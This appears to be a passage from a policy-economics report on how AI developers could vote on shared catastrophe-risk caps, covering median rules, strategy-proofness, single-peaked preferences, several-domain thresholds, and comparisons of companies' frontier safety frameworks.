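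Take a choice between two caps, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Suppose that, on average, a developer that prefers the strict cap would lose r times as much from the wrong decision as one that prefers the lax cap. Under the formula, the strict cap should win if at least a fraction 1/(1 + r) of the developers vote for it. If r is 1, the strict cap needs three of the five votes, as under the median. If r is 3, the fraction is a quarter, so two votes are enough and loosening takes four of five. With three units at stake for each developer that prefers the strict cap and one for each of the others, two strict votes outweigh three lax ones by six units to three, but one strict vote loses to four lax ones by three units to four. The four-of-five rule is best for any r between 1.5 and 4. Above 4, a single vote for the strict cap should be enough.

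So there is a welfare argument for stricter rules, and developers would still have no reason to lie in their votes. With more than two caps, the designer works out a separate majority for each step, under further assumptions about how preferences are distributed.

Jennings and colleagues find the best strategy-proof rule for a continuous scale, assuming that every ideal on the scale is equally likely and penalising large distances more heavily than small ones. The rule spaces n + 1 phantoms evenly from one end of the scale to the other. On a scale of probabilities from zero to 1 in 100, it gives 1 in 500 in the running example. This is close to the plain average of 1 in 450, but the rule doesn't reward exaggeration as the average does. Spacing the phantoms evenly by powers of ten from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 instead gives 1 in 10,000. The choice of scale therefore changes the cap by a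 factor of 20, although it makes no difference to the median.

The designer also needs to know what preferences to expect. Gershkov and colleagues have data for this in one of their examples, in which a large population votes and people with higher incomes want higher decisions. For the levels of income inequality typical of Western democracies, the best majority requirement is between 58% and 68%. No comparable data exist for a handful of AI developers, none of which is known to have stated an ideal cap. The designer would probably have to ask them, and they would have good reason to exaggerate, because strategy-proofness covers the vote but not the choice of voting rule. A would say that a lax cap threatens everyone, E would say that a strict one would ruin it, and whichever persuaded the designer would get a rule that suited it better.

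Even with perfect estimates, these calculations count only the voters' welfare. A catastrophe's harm to everyone else matters only as far as developers care about it. *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, 2013) notes that a designer could pursue other goals, such as making the worst-off voter as well off as possible, but this goal still covers only voters.

Adding two fixed public votes at 1 in 1,000,000 tightens the cap to 1 in 100,000, and adding four tightens it to 1 in 1,000,000. But an efficient rule never gives a result outside the range of the developers' own ideals. If all five developers wanted a cap of 1 in 100 or laxer, no placement of four fixed votes could produce a stricter one. Protecting the public when every developer wants a lax cap therefore requires giving up efficiency. Six public votes would always outvote the five developers, while a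 milder rule would only forbid caps laxer than some limit. Both rules are strategy-proof, by the first part of Moulin's theorem.

Somebody would still have to decide where to set the public's fixed votes, and those votes wouldn't change with new evidence about how dangerous the models are. If representatives of the public had real votes instead, they could respond to that evidence, and if their preferences were single-peaked, they would have the same reason as the developers to vote honestly. The theorem doesn't determine who should choose the representatives or how many votes they should have.

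## Whether a developer's preferences over a shared threshold are single-peaked

The median rule can reward lying if a developer prefers a distant cap to a nearer one on the same side of its ideal. A developer that weighs only the benefits of a laxer cap against the expected harm would not have such preferences, but one that also competes with rivals might.

### Benefits against expected harm

Suppose a developer's utility from a shared cap p on the yearly probability of catastrophe is

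u(p) = ln p − p/τ.

The model assumes that every developer takes as much risk as the cap allows. The natural logarithm, ln p, represents the benefits of going ahead, such as revenue and useful products. Each tenfold loosening of the cap adds the same benefit, about 2.3 units, but ten times as much risk as the loosening before it. The term p/τ is the expected harm, which is the probability of a catastrophe, p, multiplied by a loss of 1/τ, where τ (tau) is the developer's risk tolerance. C has a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and so counts a catastrophe as a loss of 10,000 units, while A has a tolerance of 1 in 1,000,000 and counts it as a loss of 1,000,000.

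The slope of the utility curve is 1/p − 1/τ. This is positive when p is below τ, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above τ. Utility therefore has one peak, at p = τ, and risk tolerance alone determines where each developer stands on the line from strict to lax. For C, three of the caps compare as follows:

| Cap | Benefit, ln p | Expected harm, p/τ | C's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | 0.1 | −11.6 |
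| 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | 1 | −10.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | 10 | −16.9 |

Only the differences matter, since the logarithm of any probability below one is negative. C loses 1.4 units if the cap is ten times stricter than C's ideal and 6.7 units if it is ten times laxer.

Preferences are single-peaked whenever each extra bit of risk brings less benefit than the last and at least as much harm. Once loosening the threshold stops being worthwhile, loosening it further is then never worthwhile. The benefit doesn't have to be logarithmic. If the threshold is a probability, the condition on harm is met because doubling the probability doubles the expected harm.

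Diminishing returns are a standard assumption in economics, and small differences in how fast returns diminish can produce very large differences in risk tolerance. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept in return for 30% yearly economic growth, discounting the future at 3% a year. That risk is about 45% if utility is the logarithm of consumption, which corresponds to a coefficient of risk aversion of 1. It falls to 0.28% if the coefficient is 1.5, and to about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. These figures are the planner's limits rather than ideal caps, since the planner would always prefer less risk for the same growth. But with similar differences in risk aversion, developers who agree on every fact about AI could want caps that differ by several powers of ten.

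### A riskier model than the rival's

Competition is harder to reconcile with a single peak. Suppose B, C and D vote on three caps: 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. D has a finished model with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and its main rival has a similar model with a risk of 1 in 20,000.

| Cap | Who may release | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Neither | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Only the rival | 0 |
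| 1 in 1,000 | Both | 1 |

D likes the lax cap best and dislikes the middle cap, 1 in 10,000, most, because under it the rival takes D's customers. Suppose B votes for 1 in 100,000 and C for 1 in 10,000. If D votes honestly, the median is 1 in 10,000 and D gets nothing. If D votes for 1 in 100,000 instead, that becomes the median and D gets 0.4. The same dishonest vote also helps D when all five developers vote, because it again moves the median from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

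The payoffs are invented, but their order is plausible. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, a firm in this model would therefore rank both firms advancing first, neither advancing second, and only its rival advancing last.

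D's problem arises because it knows whose model is riskier. Suppose instead that the vote takes place before either model exists, and D thinks its own is as likely to be the safer one as the riskier one. Under the middle cap, D then has an even chance of being the only developer allowed to release. Having the market to itself should be worth at least 1 to D, so the middle cap is worth at least 0.5 on average. That is more than the 0.4 D gets from the strict cap, so its preferences are single-peaked again. If having the market to itself is worth exactly 1, they stay single-peaked as long as D thinks it has at least a 40% chance of having the safer model.

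This is a good reason to set a threshold before anyone has tested the models it will apply to. Setting it early would not help with a developer that already expects its models to be riskier than everyone else's, perhaps because it releases them for anyone to download.

### A threshold strict enough to help, or none

A developer might think that a moderate threshold imposes the burdens of regulation but leaves most of the danger. It would then prefer either a strict threshold or none to a moderate one.

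Fudenberg and Koh's model can produce this preference. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm's AI stays within what that research can handle. Beyond that point, the risk can jump. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and that loss is the only harm they take into account.

Suppose that safety advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, that firms discount future profits at 15% a year, and that a year of full-speed progress by both raises their profits by about 10%. Once AI gets ahead of safety, the risk of disaster is 6% a year, however far ahead it is. Starting with both firms level with safety, the model's formulas give these values for three agreements:

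| Agreement | Value to each firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Never get ahead of safety | 10.0 |
| Get at most 2.5 years of full-speed progress ahead | 7.5 |
| No limit | 9.1 |

The middle agreement is the worst because the firms face the full 6% risk while giving up much of the growth. Suppose a firm with these preferences is one of three voters, and of the other two, one wants the middle agreement and the other wants no limit. If the firm votes honestly for the strict agreement, the middle one wins. If it votes for no limit, no limit wins, which it prefers to the middle agreement even though its first choice is the strict one.

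The limit in this example is on capability. If AI's capability can double while the yearly risk stays the same, harm levels off and the argument for a single peak no longer applies. This matters because developers' own frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds. A cap on probability avoids this particular problem.

A weak standard can also change how companies divide the work of making AI safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In their numerical example, if the two split revenue equally, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation and each company's payoff is 0.19. If regulation sets a minimum of 0.49 for the specialist alone, the general-purpose company spends nothing on safety. The specialist has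 to make up the difference, its payoff falls to almost zero, and safety falls to 0.49. Minimums of 0.5 for the general-purpose company and 1 for the finished product raise safety to 1 and each company's payoff to 0.25.

The specialist would therefore rank strong regulation first, no regulation second and weak regulation last. The comparison doesn't cleanly test single-peakedness, because strong regulation also covers an extra company, and the two companies are partners rather than rivals.

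### A floor that developers may exceed

The utility model assumes that every developer takes all the risk the cap allows, but a developer can take less. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose common minimum standards that any company may exceed. Under such standards, A can keep its own models at 1 in 1,000,000 however the vote turns out, so its vote matters mainly because it can affect how much risk the other four take.

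Developers care how much protection other developers provide. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as saying that its framework can protect society effectively only if other organisations "provide similar levels of protection", and they find related statements from Anthropic and OpenAI.

To see how a floor changes the vote, suppose that the figures in the running example are the risks developers would choose for their own models, and that each developer minds a catastrophe equally whoever causes it. Its utility is then ln q − S/τ, where q is its own yearly risk and S is the sum of all five developers' risks. Each developer operates at the shared cap or its own figure, whichever is stricter.

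C would choose 1 in 10,000 for itself. But a cap below that level also restrains D and E, so each unit of risk that C gives up removes three units in total. C's ideal shared cap is therefore three times stricter than its own figure:

| Developer | Risk it would choose for itself | Laxer rivals | Ideal shared cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 1 in 5,000,000 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 1 in 400,000 |
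| C | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 30,000 |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| E | 1 in 100 | 0 | 1 in 100 |

The median is 1 in 30,000. None of the five developers' preferences has a second peak, so the median rule still works, and it gives a stricter cap than C's own practice would suggest. E doesn't mind whether the cap is 1 in 100 or laxer, since neither would affect anyone, but this gives it no reason to lie.

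A second peak can appear when the risk levels developers would choose without a rule are closer together. For example, one developer might choose a risk of 1 in 1,000, while its four rivals would each choose 3 in 10,000. The first developer's utility is highest, at −9.1, under a cap of 1 in 1,000 or laxer. A cap of 3 in 10,000 lowers its utility to −9.6, because it has to cut its own risk while its rivals don't cut theirs. Tightening the cap to 1 in 5,000 raises its utility slightly, to −9.5, because the rivals then have to cut their risk too. The dip is small, but it would be enough to make a false vote worthwhile in some cases.

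All of this holds only if strict developers can stay strict. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts weaker standards, others come under pressure to match it. If that pressure lowers every developer's standards to the floor, the floor works like a uniform limit and the original utility model applies.

### Profiting from rivals' costs

A developer may want a strict threshold because complying would cost its competitors more. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

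This motive doesn't necessarily create a second peak. Suppose C can meet strict caps more cheaply than its rivals, and each tenfold tightening wins it the same amount of extra business. Its utility becomes (1 − a) ln p − p/τ, where a measures this advantage. If a is below 1, there is still one peak, at (1 − a)τ. With a = 0.5, for example, C's ideal moves from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If a is 1 or more, C always prefers a stricter cap, so its preferences are also single-peaked, with the peak at the strict end. The median rule still gives C no reason to lie, but its honest vote partly reflects its commercial interests, and nobody could tell how much from the vote alone.

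Preferences may not be single-peaked if tightening the cap suddenly drives rivals out of business. Suppose this happens at 1 in 1,000,000 and gives C a bonus. Without the bonus, C's utility is −13.8 at that cap, −11.6 at 1 in 100,000 and −10.2 at 1 in 10,000. If the bonus is above 2.2, C prefers both 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000 to the cap between them, 1 in 100,000. If it is above 3.6, the strictest cap becomes C's first choice, but C still likes 1 in 100,000 less than the caps on either side. Being able to leave the agreement can create a second peak in a similar way.

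### When developers differ only in risk tolerance

Dips in developers' preferences don't undermine honest voting if the developers differ in only one respect. *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2006) studies a condition called single-crossing, which doesn't restrict the shape of any one voter's preferences. It requires that the voters can be lined up so that whenever one of them prefers the laxer of two options, everyone further along the line does too. Economists often use this condition for votes on income tax, where richer voters tend to want lower rates.

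Differences in risk tolerance can order developers in this way. Suppose a developer's utility is B(p) − H(p)/τ, where τ is its risk tolerance and the benefit B and harm H both increase as the cap p gets laxer. A higher τ gives the added harm less weight, so if D thinks a given loosening is worthwhile, E, with its higher τ, must think so too. This is true even if benefits accelerate or harms level off as the cap loosens.

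Suppose a strict, a middle and a lax cap have benefits of 0, 1 and 8 and harms of 0, 4 and 10. Most of the benefit comes from the last step, so moderate risk is a poor bargain. Four levels of risk tolerance give four rankings:

| Risk tolerance τ | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Strict, middle, lax |
| 1 | Strict, lax, middle |
| 2 | Lax, strict, middle |
| 5 | Lax, middle, strict |

The two rankings with the middle cap last are not single-peaked. Saporiti nevertheless proves that the median rule is strategy-proof for single-crossing preferences, for groups as well as individuals. Suppose the median is one developer's ideal cap, and a more tolerant developer wants a laxer one. As before, by lying, the more tolerant developer could only make the median stricter. But the developer at the median prefers that cap to every stricter one, so by single-crossing the more tolerant developer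 does too. A lie that moved the median would therefore leave the more tolerant developer worse off.

This argument works only if the result is an actual developer's ideal cap. Suppose three developers honestly vote strict, strict and lax, and the rule adds phantom votes at the middle and lax caps. The median of the five votes is the middle cap. If one of the strict voters ranks the caps strict, lax, middle, this is its worst result, and it can get the lax cap by voting for it. Saporiti shows that the only strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike and respect unanimous first choices are those that pick the vote at a fixed position when votes are ordered from strict to lax. The four-of-five rule therefore keeps its guarantee, but a rule that requires larger majorities for laxer caps loses it.

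The ballot must also allow only rankings that fit the model. No developer in the table ranks the middle cap first. If someone voted for it anyway, a developer who ranks the caps strict, lax, middle could again gain by voting lax. To prevent this, whoever runs the vote would need to know the shape of the benefits and harms well enough to leave the middle cap off the ballot.

Single-crossing also fails in the case of D's riskier model. C ranks the middle cap first and D ranks it last, so C is laxer than D when choosing between the strict and middle caps, but stricter when choosing between the middle and lax caps. The two therefore can't be placed in a consistent order from strict to lax. They differ both in how much risk they tolerate and in which model they have to sell.

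### Which rules can tolerate a second peak

The rules in the median family differ in how much of a voter's ranking must be regular. Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, identify the largest set of preferences for which each rule remains strategy-proof. In that set, a voter's preferences must be single-peaked over the results that are still possible once it has submitted its report. Any other result the voter could bring about by changing its report must also be worse for it than the still-possible results between that result and the voter's ideal.

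Under the median rule with three or more voters, one developer's report can't rule out any cap, because the others could all vote for the same one. For honest voting to always be its best choice, the developer's preferences therefore have to be single-peaked across the whole scale. If the strictest vote wins, a report of 1 in 1,000 rules out every laxer cap. The developer then only has to prefer caps less as they get stricter than its ideal, and it can rank the laxer caps in any order. If the laxest vote wins, the requirement applies only to caps laxer than its ideal.

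This makes a difference for two of the problem cases:

| Ranking, best to worst | Median | Strictest vote wins | Laxest vote wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax, strict, middle (riskier model) | Can gain by lying | Can gain by lying | Cannot gain |
| Strict, lax, middle (strict or nothing) | Can gain by lying | Cannot gain | Can gain by lying |

The median does worst in this table, and Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, show more generally that no rule with phantom votes is more manipulable than the median. They call one rule more manipulable than another if every voter who could ever gain by lying under the second could also do so under the first, and some voters could gain only under the first. By this measure, the four-of-five rule is exactly as manipulable as the median, and the rules that select the strictest or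 laxest vote are less manipulable.

If a rule must adopt any cap that all voters rank first, the least manipulable choices put all n − 1 phantom votes at one point. These are the same rules that protect against extra votes from affiliated companies. Under these rules, the adopted cap always lies between a developer's reported cap and that point, so fewer departures from single-peaked preferences can give the developer a reason to misreport.

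Developers can also make lying less useful by narrowing the range of possible results. If they agreed beforehand that the cap had to be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, D could not release its riskier model under any allowed cap. It would prefer caps strict enough to stop its rival, and its preferences within the range would have no dip. However, the choice of range might then be the most important decision, and it would need its own procedure.

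Arribillaga and Massó's measure covers which preferences can make lying profitable, not how often developers would lie. D can impose the cap of 1 in 100,000 by itself when the strictest vote wins, but under the median with three voters it also needs B's vote. A rule that is less manipulable by their measure could therefore lead to more false votes if developers with riskier models were common.

### Giving developers with a dip a separate question

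Economists call D's preferences single-dipped because D has one worst option and likes options more the further they are from it in either direction. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues find all the strategy-proof rules for a group in which some voters have single-peaked preferences and others have single-dipped ones, provided everyone knows which type each voter has.

Every such rule can work in two steps. First, the voters with a peak report their ideals, which narrows the choice to one option or two neighbouring ones. If two are left, the voters with a dip help choose between them. In the example with B, C and D, one such rule would take B's vote for 1 in 100,000 and C's vote for 1 in 10,000, then let D choose between them. D would honestly choose 1 in 100,000, a result it could get under the median only by lying.

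The method has limited use. If any number between two limits can win, no two options are neighbours, and developers whose preferences have a dip have no influence. To give them influence, the group would have to restrict the vote to a short list of caps. It would also need to know whose preferences have a dip, which in D's case means knowing whose model is riskier. If any voter might have either kind of preference, Gibbard and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies again.

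### What the published frameworks reveal

There is no direct evidence on whether AI developers' preferences are single-peaked. Developers give positions in their safety frameworks, but a test of single-peakedness requires each developer's ranking of the alternatives.

Anterola and colleagues compare three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI has two levels defined by what a model can do, and Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no threshold for this risk. We can't tell from this comparison whether OpenAI, if it had to accept someone else's threshold, would prefer one slightly stricter than its own or one much stricter. A company also chooses its own framework knowing that it doesn't bind anyone else, so the policy it prefers for itself may differ from its ideal shared threshold, as C's did with the floor.

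The positions are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 12% for how well it defines the company's risk tolerance. It recommends that the company state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much risk it adds to some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers use human performance or their own previous model as the baseline, and others use competitors' models. A developer that uses competitors' models may not have a fixed ideal threshold, because a shared threshold would change those models.

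To test directly for single-peaked preferences, someone the developers trust could privately ask the people who would cast each vote to compare neighbouring caps. Five caps require only four comparisons: 1 in 1,000,000 against 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 10,000, and so on. Going from strict to lax, a developer with single-peaked preferences will switch at most once, from preferring the laxer cap to preferring the stricter one. A switch in the other direction reveals a dip. D, for instance, would choose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 10,000, and then 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 10,000. Testing for single-crossing would take all ten comparisons from every developer.

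The interviewer should repeat the questions for a uniform limit and for a floor, and ask them before and after the developers learn how their latest models compare. If dips appeared only afterwards, voting earlier would solve much of the problem. The interviewer could also ask each developer what it expects to earn if both it and its main rival can release, if neither can, and if only the rival can.

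Developers might distort their answers about their preferences if they expected those answers to influence the choice of voting rule. Records of real decisions would be harder to fake. For example, suppose a standards body voted on a series of proposed caps, and a company supported both a much stricter and a much laxer alternative to the same middle cap. Unless the company was already voting strategically, its preferences would not be single-peaked.

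## When there are several thresholds to choose

Frontier safety frameworks set separate thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Packages of thresholds can't always be ranked from strict to lax, because one package can be stricter than another on cyberattacks but laxer on biological weapons. Developers could vote on each threshold separately or combine all the risks into one measure, but both methods have drawbacks.

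### How the frameworks differ

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks. By its counts, which Anterola and colleagues cite, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, eight have conditions for halting development, and nine have rules on how often to evaluate models. All twelve have some accountability mechanism.

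The details vary much more. Anterola and colleagues set out the cyber thresholds of the three leading companies, paraphrased here:

| Company and framework | Cyber threshold | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None. An earlier version described a worrying capability but left the exact threshold undecided | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Outcome |
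| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Capability |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Capability |

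These differences had practical effects in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. OpenAI classified the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

The missing threshold is poor evidence that Anthropic would vote for a lax one. To comply with California law, Anthropic publishes a separate framework that sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and other risks. A voting rule would need to specify how to treat a developer that has no stated position in a domain.

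Thresholds within one domain can also be hard to rank by strictness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares eight companies' cyber thresholds. Amazon's threshold covers help for a moderately skilled attacker, while one of Magic's conditions is that an expert attacker's costs fall tenfold. Meta includes large-scale fraud. Ranking these thresholds requires estimating how much harm each would allow.

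The differences may be narrowing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds among the industry body's members. But agreeing on wording would not settle how much risk is tolerable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies score below 25% on defining their risk tolerance.

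### Changes since the comparison

Some of the texts that Anterola and colleagues compared were already out of date when their study appeared on 20 July 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) had amended the announcement of its framework in April 2026 to introduce Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical level. The new version also raises the security standard for misuse risks.

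In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May and revised the one for automated research on 8 July. The July version, which Anthropic listed as current on 2 December, still has no cyber threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal obligations in California and the European Union, has three cyber tiers. The upper two closely match High and Critical. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. Anterola and colleagues had found no equivalent of the Critical level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

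A vote on thresholds would therefore need a date for the next vote. The Anthropic policy alone has had five versions in 2026.

### Putting each risk in common units

Anterola and colleagues measure the harm from cyberattacks as expected yearly damage in dollars. They divide cybercrime into ten types and, for each, multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume that a model like Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60% would succeed and cost $4 million each. The added damage would be $12 billion a year.

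Across all ten types, they estimate that offering such a model to the general public would add about $68 billion of damage a year. Letting anyone download it would double the damage, while restricting it to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion. They compare these figures with $1 billion, the amount of damage at which California law treats a single incident as catastrophic.

Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, but the baseline of $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year comes from an outside estimate, which ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the bottom of that range, public access would add $13.6 billion. The low figure for vetted customers is much less certain, because it depends on untested guesses about how well companies can keep attackers out.

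As a minimum standard, they propose requiring extra safeguards for any model that can complete the simulated network attack within a fixed computing budget. This standard doesn't fit their damage estimates very well, because under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the attack would still add about $50 billion in damage a year, mostly through phishing, fraud and other low-skill crime.

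They also try to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the standard by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success always meets that requirement.

For biological weapons, the unit is expected casualties. The three companies have similar lower thresholds, which all concern help for people with limited expertise or resources. But Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet support a numerical limit. They would need to estimate the chance of success at each of six stages, from planning an attack to avoiding detection, and there have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to base those estimates on.

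Existing tests of biological risk mostly cover planning and laboratory knowledge, where models already do well. Few cover producing and delivering a weapon, where attackers face the greatest practical obstacles. In Anthropic's trials of the whole process, one model multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and a later one by 1.97, just below a warning level of 2. A still later model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the results had no confidence intervals. Developers could vote on a cap for biological risk now, but nobody could reliably tell whether a model was under it.

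Automated AI research was the easiest case. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of AI progress, while OpenAI's was a fivefold increase for several months. A doubling that lasts a year produces an extra year of progress. A fivefold increase for three months adds the same amount, because it fits 15 months of progress into three. Google DeepMind's threshold, progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", is vague enough to fit either.

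Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold of progress at five times the historical trend for at least three months, measured by an index of benchmark scores. By their calculation, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend. Anthropic's July revision weakens the equivalence, because the doubling must now also be measured against the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much to research.

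They chose OpenAI's figure because it is less demanding, and every company has in effect accepted it. This is equivalent to a voting rule under which the laxest vote wins, so the floor would not change if Anthropic tightened its threshold.

### A separate median for each limit

If the developers agree on a scale for each domain, they could vote on all the limits at once and take the median in each domain.

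This is strategy-proof if every developer prefers one package to another whenever the first lies between the developer's ideal and the second in every domain. Let m be the package that wins if a developer votes honestly and m′ the package that wins if it lies. By the proof for a single threshold, m lies between the developer's ideal and m′ in each domain, or equals one of them. The developer therefore likes m at least as much as m′.

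Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) introduced this version of single-peakedness in *Generalized Median Voter Schemes and Committees*. This condition implies that a developer's best limit in one domain does not depend on the limits in the others. They proved that, if every combination of limits can win, the strategy-proof rules are those that apply a median-type rule to each domain separately.

In *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters*, Border and Jordan (1983) had found a similar result for continuous scales. If preferences in each domain are independent of the other domains, any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimous votes must decide each domain separately.

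The rules can differ between domains, and honest voting would remain safe. For example, developers could use the plain median for cyberattacks and require four votes out of five to loosen the biological limit.

Separate medians can also produce a combination that isn't allowed. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) describes five freelancers dividing a budget between marketing, infrastructure and member benefits. The medians of their ideal shares are 30%, 40% and 20%, which leaves 10% of the money unallocated. Developers would have the same problem if they fixed the total risk across domains before voting on each domain's share.

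### When one limit depends on another

Developers' preferences may not be independent across domains. According to Anthropic's policy, automated AI research could accelerate progress so much that all the other threats listed in the policy develop very quickly. A developer with this worry might accept a lax cyber limit if the limit on automated AI research is strict, but want a strict cyber limit otherwise.

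Suppose A, B and C vote on both limits, using a scale from 0 (strictest) to 10 (laxest). B's ideal is 6 for cyber and 2 for research. Its utility from a cyber limit x and a research limit y is

u(x, y) = −(x − 6)² − (y − 2)² − (4/3)(x − 6)(y − 2).

The last term makes B want a stricter cyber limit as the research limit gets laxer. A and C both vote for a research limit of 8, so that limit is 8 whatever B does. A votes for a cyber limit of 0 and C votes for 10, so B's vote decides the cyber limit.

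If B votes honestly, the result is 6 and 8, and its utility is −36. If it claims to want 2 on cyber, the result is 2 and 8, and its utility rises to −20. B gains by lying even though its preferences have a single peak in each domain when the other limit is fixed.

If developers voted on research first, B would know the research limit and could vote honestly on cyber. But the first result would influence everyone's votes in the second round, so developers could have a reason to misreport in the first. Border and Jordan proved that there is no general solution. If voters can have any quadratic preferences, including ones like B's, every strategy-proof rule that always adopts a unanimous choice is dictatorial.

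Limits on harm should interact less than limits on capability. If faster research makes a given cyber capability more dangerous, a cap on cyber damage already covers the added danger. In the earlier utility model, the ideal cap in each domain also doesn't depend on the caps in other domains, as long as benefits and expected harms are additive across domains.

However, a developer's benefits from each threshold may not simply sum, because developers often sell one general-purpose model. If the biological limit prevents the model's release, the developer gains nothing from a lax cyber limit, which may help its rivals. Safeguards aimed at one domain reduce this problem. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers to guard against chemical and biological misuse while offering the rest of the model's abilities.

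### A compromise that separate votes miss

Even when the limits are independent and everyone votes honestly, separate medians can give a package that every developer likes less than some alternative. Suppose X, Y and Z each want one unit of laxness in a different domain and none elsewhere:

| | Cyber | Biology | Research | Distance from each developer's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's ideal | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
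| Y's ideal | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Z's ideal | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Separate medians | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal compromise | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.82 |

In each domain, two of the three developers want zero, so the median is zero. But all three prefer the equal compromise if they judge packages by straight-line distance from their ideal. X's distance from the compromise is √((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²), or about 0.82. X accepts a little unwanted laxness on biology and research in return for some of the laxness it wants on cyber.

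The loss can also make the result less safe. Suppose each developer instead wants zero in a different domain and one unit in the other two. The median is then one unit in every domain, which is laxer overall than any developer wanted. All three would prefer two thirds of a unit in each domain.

With two domains and an odd number of developers voting, no package can be better for everyone than the separate medians. Suppose a proposal would loosen the cyber limit and tighten the biological one. A majority of developers have ideal cyber limits at or stricter than the median, so they dislike the first change. A majority also have ideal biological limits at or laxer than the median, so they dislike the second. Any two majorities share at least one developer, who dislikes both changes. Three majorities need not share a member, so with three domains a package can be better for everyone.

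The loss also depends on how developers weigh differences. If X adds up the gaps in the three domains, the medians are 1 unit from its ideal and the compromise is 4/3 units away, so X prefers the medians. Shapiro and Talmon describe the median as efficient when options lie on several separate lines, which is correct when distance is measured this way. With straight-line distance, one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total, and everyone can gain from a compromise.

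Averaging honest reports would produce the equal compromise. But X could report three units for cyber instead of one, moving the average to one unit on cyber and a third of a unit on each of the others, only 0.47 from X's ideal. If all three did the same, the average would be one unit everywhere, which is 1.41 from each ideal and worse than the separate medians.

### Voting on whole packages

Shapiro and Talmon propose a procedure in which members vote on a package as a whole. Members first submit sealed votes for their ideals. Once the votes are public, members can propose compromises. A proposal's value to each member is how much closer it is to that member's ideal than the status quo is. If the number of members is odd and a simple majority is required, the proposal with the highest median value wins, provided that value is positive.

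They define the "compromise gap" as the difference between the best result any member's ideal can achieve and the best result any package can achieve. The gap is zero when the options lie on a single line. With more dimensions it can be positive, but they prove a bound on it and find in simulations that a simple method of generating proposals narrows it.

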